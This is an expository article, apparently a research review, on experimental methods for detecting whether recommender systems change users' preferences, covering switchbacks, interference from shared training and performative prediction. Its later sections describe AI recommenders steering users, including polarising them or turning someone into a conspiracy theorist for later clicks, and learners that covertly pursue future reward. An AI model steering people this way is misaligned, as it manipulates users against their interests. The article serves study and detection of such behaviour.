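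If *g* is 0.1 percentage points, six months of the adaptive feed would raise interest by 4.3 points, about as much as in the earlier holdout example. In the switchback experiment, interest would rise by about 2.2 points on both on-days and off-days. An analyst might well attribute the rise to the election and conclude that the feed was only tracking it, although the feed had caused the whole rise.

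Strict alternation would be slightly worse. Every off-day would follow an on-day, so readers would be about 0.5*g* more interested in politics on off-days, and the adaptive feed would appear to reduce their interest.

Daily switching is much better at measuring a feed's present effect. In the holdout example, it should find roughly the 7 points that came from the current feed, because the same readers see both feeds and their preferences are about the same on both kinds of day.

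Short treatments can give misleading results even in markets where effects last only hours. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (Xiong, Chin and Taylor, 2024) used earlier experiments at a ride-sharing company to estimate how each treatment's total effect developed over time. The effect changed sign in 68% of cases. A new surge-pricing algorithm, for example, may put riders off at first but then attract more drivers, which shortens waits and leads to more rides.

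### Adding up the delayed effects

The analyst can still detect the change in preferences from the coin tosses by looking for delayed effects. In the example, interest is *g* higher on days after an on-day than on days after an off-day. Grouping the days by the coin toss 30 days earlier gives a difference of about 0.5*g*. The differences for all delays add up to 44*g*, the full long-run effect.

*Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (Liang and Recht, 2023) develops a method of this kind. They assume that each treatment adds a fixed series of delayed effects to later outcomes, regardless of when it happens or which other treatments people get. That assumption would be wrong if readers were easier to influence close to the election, or if a tenth day of political video had less effect than the first.

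Noise is also a problem. Suppose *g* is 0.1 points, and other causes, such as the day's news, make the share of political clicks vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. After a year of daily coin tosses, the estimate for each delay would have a standard error of about 0.2 points, twice the largest daily effect. The effects at the first 130 delays should add up to 4.2 points, and the estimate of that total would have a standard error of about 2.4 points if the noise on different days is unrelated. But a big political story can last for weeks, which would make the total much less certain. More readers wouldn't help much, because they all hear the same news and the experiment would still have only 365 coin tosses.

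The app could instead toss a separate coin for each reader every day. News would then affect the on and off groups equally, and the estimates would be far more precise. But readers with different feeds could again influence each other, which a switchback is meant to prevent.

### Tests for carryover

Experimenters can also test whether past exposure matters without estimating the whole effect. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, propose a test that works even with few coin tosses and doesn't need a model of how outcomes develop. It assumes only that future treatments don't affect present outcomes. To test whether carryover lasts longer than *m* periods, an analyst would take these steps:

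1. Group the blocks into consecutive sections before the experiment starts.
2. In every second section, skip the first *m* periods and average the remaining outcomes.
3. Compare the averages of sections that came just after an on-block with those that came just after an off-block.
4. Redraw the treatments of those earlier blocks many times, using the original probabilities and leaving the outcomes as they are. Count how often the redrawn treatments produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

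If carryover ends within *m* periods, the earlier blocks can't affect the outcomes in the comparison, so the real difference should fall within the usual range of the redrawn differences. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of them, carryover probably lasts longer than *m* periods.

Liu and Zhong recommend starting with the shortest *m* and stopping at the first one that the test doesn't reject. Suppose the news app's test rejects 7 days and 14 days, but not 21. The app's developers can conclude that carryover lasts more than 14 days, but not that it ends within 21, because the test may have too little data to detect longer carryover.

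This is likely to happen with slow changes in preference. Suppose the app tosses a coin every week, uses two-week sections and tests whether carryover lasts more than seven days. In the half-life example, an on-week still raises interest by about 0.5 points in the second week after it ends. But a year contains only 13 suitable comparisons. With the same daily noise as before, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about that size, so the test would usually miss an effect that eventually reaches more than 4 points.

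A positive result would still show that what the app did weeks ago affects what readers do now. The election alone couldn't explain that effect, because the election doesn't depend on the app's coin tosses.

### Memory in the reader or in the system

Carryover tests can't show what carries the effect forward. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* that carryover may occur because users remember past treatments or because a system is slow to display new ones. In Hu and Wager's model of a ride-hailing market, drivers' beliefs and locations are both part of the same hidden state.

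Suppose a second news app has readers whose tastes never change. Each day the adaptive feed is on, it gets them to follow a few more political accounts, whose videos then appear in both feeds. Readers gradually unfollow these accounts, half of them within 30 days. If the numbers match those of the first app, the two apps will have the same clicks after every possible sequence of coin tosses, so no one could tell from the clicks which app had changed its readers' tastes.

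To tell whether an optimizer tracks changing preferences or causes the change, the experimenters would need another kind of measurement, such as the common menu or a day when everyone gets the same unpersonalized feed.

### Longer blocks

If a preference takes months to develop, the obvious fix is to switch less often. The table shows what the news app's developers would find in the half-life example if they tossed a coin at the start of each block to choose on or off, then compared all on-days with all off-days.

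| Length of each block | Expected difference | Share of the long-run effect | Coin tosses in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0% | 365 |
| 7 days | 2.9*g* | 7% | 52 |
| 30 days | 11.8*g* | 27% | 12 |
| 90 days | 25.1*g* | 57% | 4 |
| 180 days | 33.3*g* | 76% | 2 |

Discarding the first 60 days of each 90-day block would raise the expected difference to 82% of the long-run effect. But with only four blocks assigned by coin toss, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them get the same feed, which would leave nothing to compare.

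A half-life of 30 days corresponds to a mixing time of about 43 days. For a one-year experiment, Hu and Wager's formula would then give a burn-in of about 128 days per block, so only two full blocks would fit. Bojinov and colleagues' advice is even harder to follow, because 95% of the added interest takes about 130 days to fade, and an experiment 100 times as long would last 36 years. They acknowledge that their estimates are usually too noisy to be useful when carryover lasts nearly as long as the experiment.

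Newer designs don't solve this. Hu assumes that carryover ends after a fixed time, as does *Experimental Design When N Equals One* (2026). *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) leaves carryover without such a limit to future work. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*, find that infrequent switching, such as once a day, works better when carryover is large. But they assume that one day doesn't affect the next. This is plausible for ride-hailing, where few people order cars between 1 and 5 a.m., but a reader who becomes interested in politics one day will still be interested the next.

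Some effects take this long to develop. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, the music service Pandora ran a multi-year experiment on the number of ads and found that effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. YouTube tested more varied recommendations on its home page for over four months, and the increase in daily viewers kept growing.

### Changes that don't reverse

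A permanent change is even harder to detect by switching back and forth. Suppose one week of the adaptive feed gives readers a lasting interest in politics, and further weeks add nothing. After the first on-week, readers are equally interested in politics whichever feed they have, so the on-off difference is zero. A carryover test would also find almost nothing, because later coin tosses don't affect anyone's interest. Comparing readers before and after the first on-week is still possible, but the approaching election could also have raised their interest. The experiment on X suggests some attitude changes may be hard to reverse.

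In its guide to switchbacks, Statsig, which sells software for experiments, also warns that they are poorly suited to measuring long-term effects because the treatment keeps alternating. Cabify's guide recommends an ordinary A/B test when a company can keep the groups separate and the outcome concerns individual users, such as whether they order more if they can check out directly. Readers' preferences are such an outcome, so an A/B test is usually the better choice for a feed unless readers influence each other a lot.

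In medicine, researchers mainly use such designs when the patient's condition is stable and the treatment's effects are short-lived and reversible. Liang and Recht note that experiments on single patients have mostly tested fast-acting drugs for chronic conditions. These designs may not suit a study of news readers in an election year, because the readers' interest in politics is already changing and the feed's effect on it may last.

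If the app has readers in many cities, it could switch each city only once, from the frozen feed to the adaptive feed, in a randomly chosen month. Xiong and colleagues call this a staggered rollout. Cities still on the frozen feed would show how interest in politics was changing without the adaptive feed. Interference would matter less if readers mostly influenced others in the same city. The app should keep some cities on the frozen feed until the end of the experiment, since it would otherwise lose its control group just as the slowest changes became visible.

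## What happens when both groups of users train the same system?

A holdout works only if one user's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This condition is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption, and an adaptive system can easily break it. Companies usually retrain a recommender on everyone's clicks, so what the treatment group watches today can change what the control group sees tomorrow. Video makers also respond to those clicks, and users talk to each other. Switchbacks avoid this interference, but they are bad at detecting slow changes in preference.

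### Training on pooled data

Suppose the news app's engineers write new ranking software that gives a few places in each feed to series hardly anyone has watched, many of them political. Some prove popular, and the software then recommends them widely. The old software never tries them. If the new software ran the whole app from January to June, readers would end up picking political video from the common menu 32% of the time, compared with 28% under the old software, so the real effect on preferences is 4 percentage points.

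The engineers test the new software on half of the readers. Both versions share one model of what people like, which the engineers retrain nightly on both groups' clicks. Only half of the readers see the untried series, so by June the model has identified only half as many popular ones. But both versions recommend those, and both groups end up picking political video 30% of the time, so the test shows no effect. Readers picked it 20% of the time in January, and an analyst would probably attribute the whole 10-point rise to the election. The common menu can't reveal this mistake, because the two groups' preferences really are the same.

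In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Holtz and colleagues model symbiosis bias, the distortion that comes from such shared training. Leaving out a term for the size of the catalogue, their model of person *i*'s outcome is:

*Y*(*i*) = β(*i*'s algorithm) + the sum over other people *j* of *w*(*i*, *j*) × γ(*i*'s algorithm, *j*'s algorithm)

Here β is the algorithm's basic effect, and *w*(*i*, *j*) is how much the system learns about *i* from *j*. With 1 for the new algorithm and 0 for the old one, γ(0, 1) is the effect on someone with the old algorithm of clicks that other people make under the new one. If half of the people get each algorithm and each person's weights add up to 1, the bias is roughly:

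½ × [γ(1, 0) + γ(0, 0) − γ(1, 1) − γ(0, 1)]

In the news app, clicks made under the new software raise interest in politics by up to 4 points whichever version a reader has, so γ(1, 1) and γ(0, 1) are both 4. γ(1, 0) and γ(0, 0) are both 0. The bias is −4 points, which exactly cancels the effect.

Pooling can also create an effect that wouldn't otherwise exist. Suppose the old software tries the unfamiliar series but only the new software uses the results. Then γ(1, 0) is 4 and the other values of γ are 0. The test would show a 2-point effect, although the new software would change nobody if it ran the whole app.

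*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that a test comparing two algorithms that repeatedly choose between options of unknown quality can even rank the worse one higher. A greedy algorithm always takes the option with the best results so far, so it can get stuck on a bad one, and its losses then grow in proportion to the time it runs. If it shares data with an algorithm that explores, it benefits from the exploration without doing any itself, and its expected losses stay below a fixed limit. It can then look better than the algorithm it depends on. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, sharing data doesn't reverse the ranking.

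Even without new discoveries, pooled data can mislead a model. Suppose one version of the software has readers' locations and recommends football mainly to people near a stadium, who often click on it. A version without the locations would learn from the same records that everybody likes football. Merkov and colleagues simulated a similar problem and found that it lasted as long as the two versions shared a log.

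Brennan and colleagues found some evidence of symbiosis bias in a large recommender that promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. Among the control countries, viewing of recent content rose more in those that watched much the same things as the treated countries. The researchers acknowledge that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous. Countries with similar tastes might have taken up the same new videos anyway.

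### A campaign against late-night viewing

A week-long campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests how much a recommender may adapt to a small change. In 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, it raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of these users saw one of the videos, compared with 2% of the control group.

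*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed higher for about six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight.

Luo, Yao and Zhang, who ran the study, think the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content and learned from their reactions to the reminders. Over the next eight weeks, the treatment group's feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sport, and a smaller share of books and cars. Categories generally gained more if they had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign. People also became more likely to watch what the feed recommended, but this increase wasn't generally larger in those categories. It probably would have been if the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content.

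This is good evidence that a brief promotion can alter a feed for weeks, but weaker evidence about why. If the campaign got some people into the habit of watching at night, their clicks would have changed and the feed would have followed. The share of celebrity content rose by only 0.6% in those eight weeks, compared with 3.9% for games, which is odd if the recommender had mainly discovered an unmet demand for celebrities. Luo and colleagues also report that the effect on celebrity recommendations was largest among people who had previously received a moderate amount, but the differences by earlier exposure weren't statistically significant. Showing both groups the same unpersonalized feed for a day would have helped to explain why the recommendations changed.

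Luo and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds because the platform trains its recommender on data pooled from both groups. This label is reasonable if the treatment group's clicks pushed both groups' feeds in the same direction.

### Separate training data

In the news app, a data-diverted experiment, in which each group's clicks train only that group's model, would give the correct result for the control group but understate the new software's effect. The control group would pick political video 28% of the time. The new software would learn from only half of the readers and find half as many popular series, so the treatment group would reach 30%. The test would measure a difference of 2 percentage points instead of 4. With only 5% of readers in the treatment group, it would measure about 0.2 points.

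Brennan and colleagues point out that the loss of data may hurt one algorithm more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. A company can make the groups equal by giving the control group its own model and leaving everyone else out of the comparison. Both models would still have less data than in normal use, so the test would measure the influence of a feed that the company would never run.

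Separate training also takes a lot of storage and computation. Li and colleagues note that a company would have to store and train two copies of its neural networks for each test, and companies often run many tests at once.

Some researchers look for a compromise. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes training each model on everyone's data but weighting each record by how likely it was to arise under that model. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, study software that bids for advertising space and keep a record from the other group only if the two models would have chosen similar ads and made similar bids.

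In a simulation, Oh and colleagues measured how far each model's choices were from those of a model that had served everyone by itself. The distance was 6.61 with pooled data, 0.80 with separate data and 0.51 with a filter that kept 22% of the other group's records. In a live test for one advertiser, the average cost per click in local currency was 19.58 for the model that had previously served everyone, 9.73 with pooled data, 10.74 with separate data, and 20.02 and 24.94 with two filters. But the final comparison lasted only three days, and the confidence interval for the 19.58 figure runs from 13.33 to 32.16, so the live test is weak evidence about which method is best.

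These methods have another weakness in a test for changed preferences, because they correct for differences in what the two groups saw but not in how they respond to the same video. A feed that changes its users' tastes also changes those responses. By June, the two groups' tastes may differ, and training on the control group's clicks would then pull the treatment group's feed towards the tastes of users it hasn't changed.

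### Creators and sellers

Separate models don't help if both groups choose from the same videos. Any extra political videos that creators make for the treatment group can reach the control group too, which usually makes the groups more alike. If the treatment group is very small, creators may not notice any change in demand, and the test will miss any effect their response would have had.

*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, by two researchers at the gaming platform Roblox, describes a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests before its launch but a positive one afterwards. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails to suit the new format, and the recommender may have started to favour content that looked good in it. Comparisons after a launch are less reliable than randomized tests because other things may have changed at the same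 time.

Feeds can also affect whether people make videos. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, describes an eight-day experiment that removed some very popular creators from the recommendations of a random tenth of a video platform's users. These users spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos, perhaps because they felt less outclassed. Other users, including those in the control group, could presumably see the extra videos.

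A test can exaggerate an effect when both groups draw on the same limited supply. Suppose a political party has paid for a million views of its campaign videos, and the new software shows those videos more often than the old software does. In the test, the treatment group gets 700,000 views and the control group gets 300,000. If seeing the videos makes people more interested in politics, the treatment group's interest will rise more than the control group's. But if the app gave everyone the new software, the party would still get only a million views, and average interest might not change.

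### Readers who influence each other

Readers with the old software may see political videos because their friends send them. Suppose the new software directly raises a reader's interest in politics by 3 points, and every reader also picks up a quarter of the average change among all readers. If everyone had the new software, interest would rise by 4 points, because 4 = 3 + ¼ × 4. If only half of the readers get it in a test, the average change is 2 points. The treatment group gains 3.5 points and the control group gains 0.5, so the measured difference is 3 points.

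The test would overestimate the effect if readers reacted against each other. Suppose each reader was tired of hearing about politics and moved in the opposite direction by a quarter of the average change. The test would still measure a 3-point effect, but giving everyone the new software would raise interest by only 2.4 points.

### Randomizing whole regions

To limit social influence, the app could assign whole towns or groups of friends to one version of the software. This also limits interference through supply if video makers mostly serve local audiences, and interference through training if the recommender learns about readers mainly from people in the same town. The table again covers the software that tries unfamiliar series. It assumes that 80% of what the recommender learns about a reader from other people comes from that reader's own town.

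| Experiment | Old software | New software | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: each version runs the whole app | 28% | 32% | 4 points (the real effect) |
| Individuals assigned, pooled data | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Individuals assigned, separate data | 28% | 30% | 2 points |
| Towns assigned, pooled data | 28.4% | 31.6% | 3.2 points |

Comparing whole towns makes the estimate less precise. If the change in political interest varies between towns with a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with 40 towns would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, however many readers lived in them. With 10 towns, the standard error would be about 1.9 points, and a 3.2-point effect could easily look like chance.

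In simulations, Brennan and colleagues found that assigning clusters of similar users removed less bias than separating the data, but didn't make the algorithms worse by depriving them of data. They also tried dividing both the users and the videos between the two groups. This removed the most bias in their main comparison, but left each algorithm with fewer videos to recommend.

Regions that limit one kind of interference may not limit another. National commentators make videos that reach every town, so researchers may need to assign whole countries to keep the commentators' response to the new feed from reaching the control group. But there are few countries, and they hold elections at different times. If three of the five countries with the new software happened to have an election that year, researchers could mistake the effect of the campaigns for an effect of the feed. Assigning whole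 countries may also fail to stop interference through the shared recommender, which may learn more about a chess fan from chess fans abroad than from the fan's neighbours.

One way to check for interference is to give the new software to 10% of readers in half of the towns and to 90% in the others. In the example, readers with the old software would pick political video 28.7% of the time in the 10% towns and 31.3% in the 90% towns. These readers all have the same software, so the difference must come from what the app did to the people around them.

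### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Pooled retraining is one case of a more general problem. A recommender forecasts what people will like, acts on the forecast, and learns from the results. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a video that people watch because a platform predicted they would like it and displayed it prominently. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, since drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it.

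Suppose the news app forecasts that readers will want *p*% political video and fills the feed accordingly, and that readers then want (12 + 0.6*p*)%. A forecast of 20% leads them to want 24%. The engineers retrain the model, which now forecasts 24%, and readers want 26.4%. With further retraining, the forecasts and outcomes approach 30%, the level at which the forecast comes true.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces no longer changes it. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data don't respond too strongly to the forecasts and the measure of error is smooth and curved enough. In this example, readers move by 0.6 points for each point in the forecast, so each gap is 60% as large as the one before. If they moved by more than one point per point of forecast, the gap would grow.

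At the stable point, the app's forecasts are right every month, although readers would want only 24% if the engineers held the feed at 20%.

In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) propose an experiment to tell changes that predictions cause from changes that would happen anyway. They divide cases into groups, assign each group a fixed prediction regardless of what a model would predict, and swap the predictions at regular intervals. If one kind of case becomes more common mainly when it gets a particular prediction, that prediction is probably the cause.

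In simulated data, the test detected effects more often when the predictions stayed the same for longer. When there was no effect, it reported one in up to 20% of runs. It measures only changes within each interval, so it could miss a preference that takes months to develop.

### How far a platform can move people

Performative power measures how much a company could change people by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as:

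*P* = the largest value, over all actions *f* in a set *F*, of the average over people *u* of E[distance between *z*(*u*) and *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*)]

Here *z*(*u*) describes person *u* under the current algorithm, and *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) would describe the same person if the company took action *f* instead. The people could be viewers, with *z* as the time they spend on some kind of video, or creators, with *z* as the length or style of what they make. Because the formula averages distances, opposite changes don't cancel out. If a feed made half of its readers 10 points more interested in politics and the other half 6 points less, the average change would be 2 points but the average distance would be 8. An experiment can measure only the average change, which gives a lower bound on the average distance.

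Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured such a bound for web searches. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their results and collected data on about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average. Moving it down while also adding ads or shopping boxes cut its clicks by 66%.

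This is strong evidence of influence over what people click on. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that the order of results wouldn't matter if stable preferences alone determined clicks. But people may click on the top result because they see it first or because they trust Google, without any change in what they want.

Researchers could measure power over preferences by letting *z* be what people choose from a common menu. When the news app compared its adaptive feed with several other feeds, the largest difference in readers' choices was 4 points, so the app's power over this preference would be at least 4 points for that set of alternatives. Researchers couldn't tell from this figure whether readers welcomed the change or whether it raised the app's score. They can calculate the figure without knowing what a company is trying to maximize, so it can't show that the system chose its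 outputs because of the change.

The estimate also depends on how well the experiment deals with interference. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use experiments on individuals to estimate a platform's power, and they assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. That is plausible for a single web search, since people rarely see each other's clicks. Over six months on a feed that trains on everyone's data, the assumption could fail badly enough that the experiment would show no power when the true figure is 4 points.

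## How could one show that the system steers towards the change?

Even if an experiment deals with all this interference and shows that the news app's feed makes readers more interested in politics, the feed may not be steering them towards this change, because a feed that picks videos at random can also change people.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side raises users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%. Suppose that each right-wing article adds 5 percentage points to this user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones (a made-up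 figure).

A random feed shows about ten right-wing articles out of 30, and seven are enough to take the user from 40% to 75%. A feed that always shows the article most likely to get the next click sticks to left-wing ones, and the user stays at 40%. An experiment comparing the two would correctly find that the random feed polarizes people, although that feed doesn't choose articles for their effects.

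To test for steering, researchers have to change the optimizer, the part of the system that learns what to show, and see what it does differently.

### Would the system have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would charge a different price if its customers were more sensitive to prices, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

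If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. The same goes for most recommenders once their training has stopped. Researchers who test only the finished software could miss steering that came from its training, so they may need to retrain it under different conditions.

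Kasirzadeh and Evans compare a recommender with the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. They say the real one exploits "user tampering" if the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation. This definition seems too broad. A feed that considers only the next click could learn that people who have seen many political videos tend to click on more of them. In a world where videos didn't change anyone, it might not learn this and would then recommend different things. The definition would then count the real feed as exploiting user tampering, even though it was only responding to a change it had caused by accident.

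*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a narrower test. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it, provided that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

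In an earlier example, the news app showed a political video with a 4% chance of a click instead of a recipe with a 6% chance. Suppose the recipe would make the reader as interested in politics as the video would. An app that chose the video to create that interest would now show the recipe, which is more likely to be clicked, while an app that chose the video because a sponsor had paid for it would still show the video.

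Researchers can't offer a real feed such a recipe, but they can run four more practical tests. The table shows the results they would expect from a feed that only tracks preferences, one that changes them as a side effect, and one that steers them.

| Test | Tracking | Side effect | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the feed plan further ahead | Preferences develop as before | Influence may rise or fall | Influence appears once the plan is long enough for it to pay |
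| Give people a feed adapted to someone else | Preferences develop as before | Influence may rise or fall | Influence usually falls, or comes too late to pay |
| Stop changed preferences from raising the score, then retrain | Same outputs | Same outputs | Different outputs |
| Train the system in a toy setting where influence pays | Ignores the opportunity | Influences people no more than if it didn't pay | Learns to influence people |

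### Changing the planning horizon

A system's planning horizon is how far ahead its training counts rewards. In the example with the left-wing user, each right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one would. But it also adds 0.05 expected clicks to every left-wing article that follows, until the user reaches 75%. The table shows the best plan for each horizon.

| Articles planned ahead | Right-wing articles shown first | Chance of a click on later left-wing articles | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with left-wing articles only |
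|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 4.2 | 4 |
| 20 | 7 | 75% | 10.45 | 8 |
| 30 | 7 | 75% | 17.95 | 12 |

Polarizing the user doesn't benefit a feed that plans five articles ahead, but it greatly benefits one that plans 30 ahead. If engineers lengthened the planning horizon and the feed began to show right-wing articles that this user rarely clicks on, they would have good reason to suspect steering.

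Recommenders with a longer horizon also influenced users more in the 2022 simulations by Carroll and colleagues, while random recommendations moved users in the opposite direction. All the simulated users responded to recommendations in the same way, so the differences must come from the recommenders.

But influence doesn't always grow with the horizon. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points when it shows him the first conspiracy, because he dislikes it, but gains 100 for each later one. Influencing him is therefore worthwhile only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. The paper contrasts this with clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less. A system that plans one step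 ahead will always choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may avoid it. According to the paper, this was one of the reasons YouTube explored longer horizons.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues count clickbait as influence that the system has an incentive to exert. It isn't steering, though, because clickbait loses users' trust, which lowers the system's later score. An experimenter who measured only how much users changed might find that a feed changed them less with a longer horizon, and wrongly conclude that it had been steering them with the shorter one.

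A feed with a longer horizon may also give up some clicks to learn what someone likes, rather than to change it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender spent much of the first quarter of each session testing how users responded to different sources. The news app might similarly show a few political videos to a reader who has never had a chance to click on one.

### Giving people someone else's feed

In animal-learning research, experimenters sometimes give two animals the same food or shocks at the same times, but only one animal's behaviour controls when they come. They call the other animal a yoked control. If only the first animal changes, the food or shocks alone can't explain the change.

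The news app could do this with pairs of readers. A coin toss decides which of the two is the leader. The feed adapts to the leader's clicks, and the partner gets the same videos in the same order. (CCD-Switch, which chooses one person's recommendations from another's record, is a relative of this design.)

Suppose half of the readers are football fans and half are cooks. Videos about stadium funding get only the fans interested in politics, and videos about food prices get only the cooks interested. If the feed shows each leader the kind that works on them, the leaders' interest in politics might rise by 4 points. With random pairs, half of the partners share their leader's hobby, so the partners' interest would rise by 2 points on average.

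The difference shows that matching videos to people makes the feed more influential, but not that the feed matches them in order to influence people. Football fans may just click on stadium videos more often. One could look for steering by repeating the experiment with a short and a long planning horizon. If the gap between leaders and partners grew with the horizon while the leaders clicked less at first, the influence would be less likely to be a side effect.

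This test misses steering that works equally well on everyone. For example, if one political series hooked fans and cooks alike, leaders and partners would change by the same amount.

This comparison can also mislead when people react against what they see. Suppose a right-wing partner gets the articles that the long-run feed chose for the left-wing user, seven from the right and then 23 from the left. If the partner's reactions mirror the left-wing user's, the left-wing articles polarize the partner just as strongly. But the partner clicks only about 5 times, compared with the left-wing user's 18, because right-wing articles become more appealing to the partner only after the feed has stopped showing them. Experimenters should therefore record when people change and whether the change raises the score, as well as how much they change.

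### Blocking the route to the score

Researchers can also remove a feed's reward for changing people without preventing it from changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes doing this by training a system only on the rewards that reach it by permitted routes.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone is standing in the path. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Their method instead calculates the robot's reward as if the person stayed on the path whatever the robot did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot goes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way. The method lets a system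 respond to a change without rewarding it for causing one.

In the example with the left-wing user, engineers could score every left-wing article as if the user still had a 40% chance of clicking on it. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would then get 9.9 clicks, compared with 12 for left-wing articles alone. A feed that had been steering the user would stop showing the right-wing articles after being retrained on these scores.

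This test can also separate steering from learning about the user. Suppose showing the political video instead of the recipe leads to 0.05 extra clicks later. The video is worth 0.09 clicks in total, and the recipe 0.06. If all the extra clicks come from a new taste for politics, blocking that route reduces the video's value to 0.04, so the feed switches to the recipe. But if 0.03 of them come from the feed learning of a taste the user already had, the video is still worth 0.07 and the feed keeps showing it, which means the new taste didn't affect the choice.

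These values are difficult to calculate because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, experiments generally can't identify the effect of a single route when it runs over several steps. The engineers would need to know how someone would behave after months of political videos if their preferences hadn't changed. Nobody is in that situation, so the engineers have to rely on a simulation or extra assumptions. They could hold preferences fixed in the calculation, but this would undervalue political videos for people whose interest was growing anyway. Or they could predict how preferences would have developed under another feed, which again requires choosing a baseline.

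Farquhar and colleagues tried several ways of blocking the route in a simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. All of them reduced the drift in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Considerable drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because users in this simulation always became more interested in whatever they saw. Blocking the route therefore tests for steering but doesn't prevent recommendations from changing preferences as a side effect.

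A more recent method combines blocking with a short horizon. *MONA* (2025) trains an AI agent to consider only the reward for its next action, and includes in that reward an overseer's judgement of whether the action is a good idea in the long run. The agent can then make useful long-term plans without learning from later rewards. If a company trained one version of a feed with MONA and another in the ordinary way, and only the ordinary version influenced people, the later rewards would probably be the reason. But an overseer might approve of videos that make viewers keener, so the MONA version could still influence people.

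### Toy settings where influence pays

A complicated system that shows no influence on preferences might still influence them if it were trained for longer or if the opportunity were easier to find. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues therefore designed "unit tests", settings so simple that a system should find the opportunity if its training rewards using it.

In one test, a system repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self, which stands in for changing users now to get more clicks later. A system that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point at the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 points, and never cooperating averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues used learning algorithms that should maximize only the present reward, so the systems shouldn't cooperate.

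Simple short-sighted algorithms passed the test. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate collected the later benefits, so they scored well and spread. The reward had not changed, and each copy still learned only from its present reward.

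A short-sighted Q-learning algorithm sometimes failed even without this selection, and kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its previous action, so the benefit of having cooperated one step earlier tended to arrive while it was cooperating again, and it credited that benefit to its present action. Engineers therefore can't assume that a feed is short-sighted just because they set its horizon to one step.

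Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles a yoked control. They moved each copy to a different environment at every step, so that another copy collected the benefits of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most cases, though with ten copies and very frequent selection it still reached 20%. When Farquhar and colleagues tried the remedy in Krueger and colleagues' news recommender, it slowed the drift at first, but it also made the recommender more accurate and eventually led to more drift.

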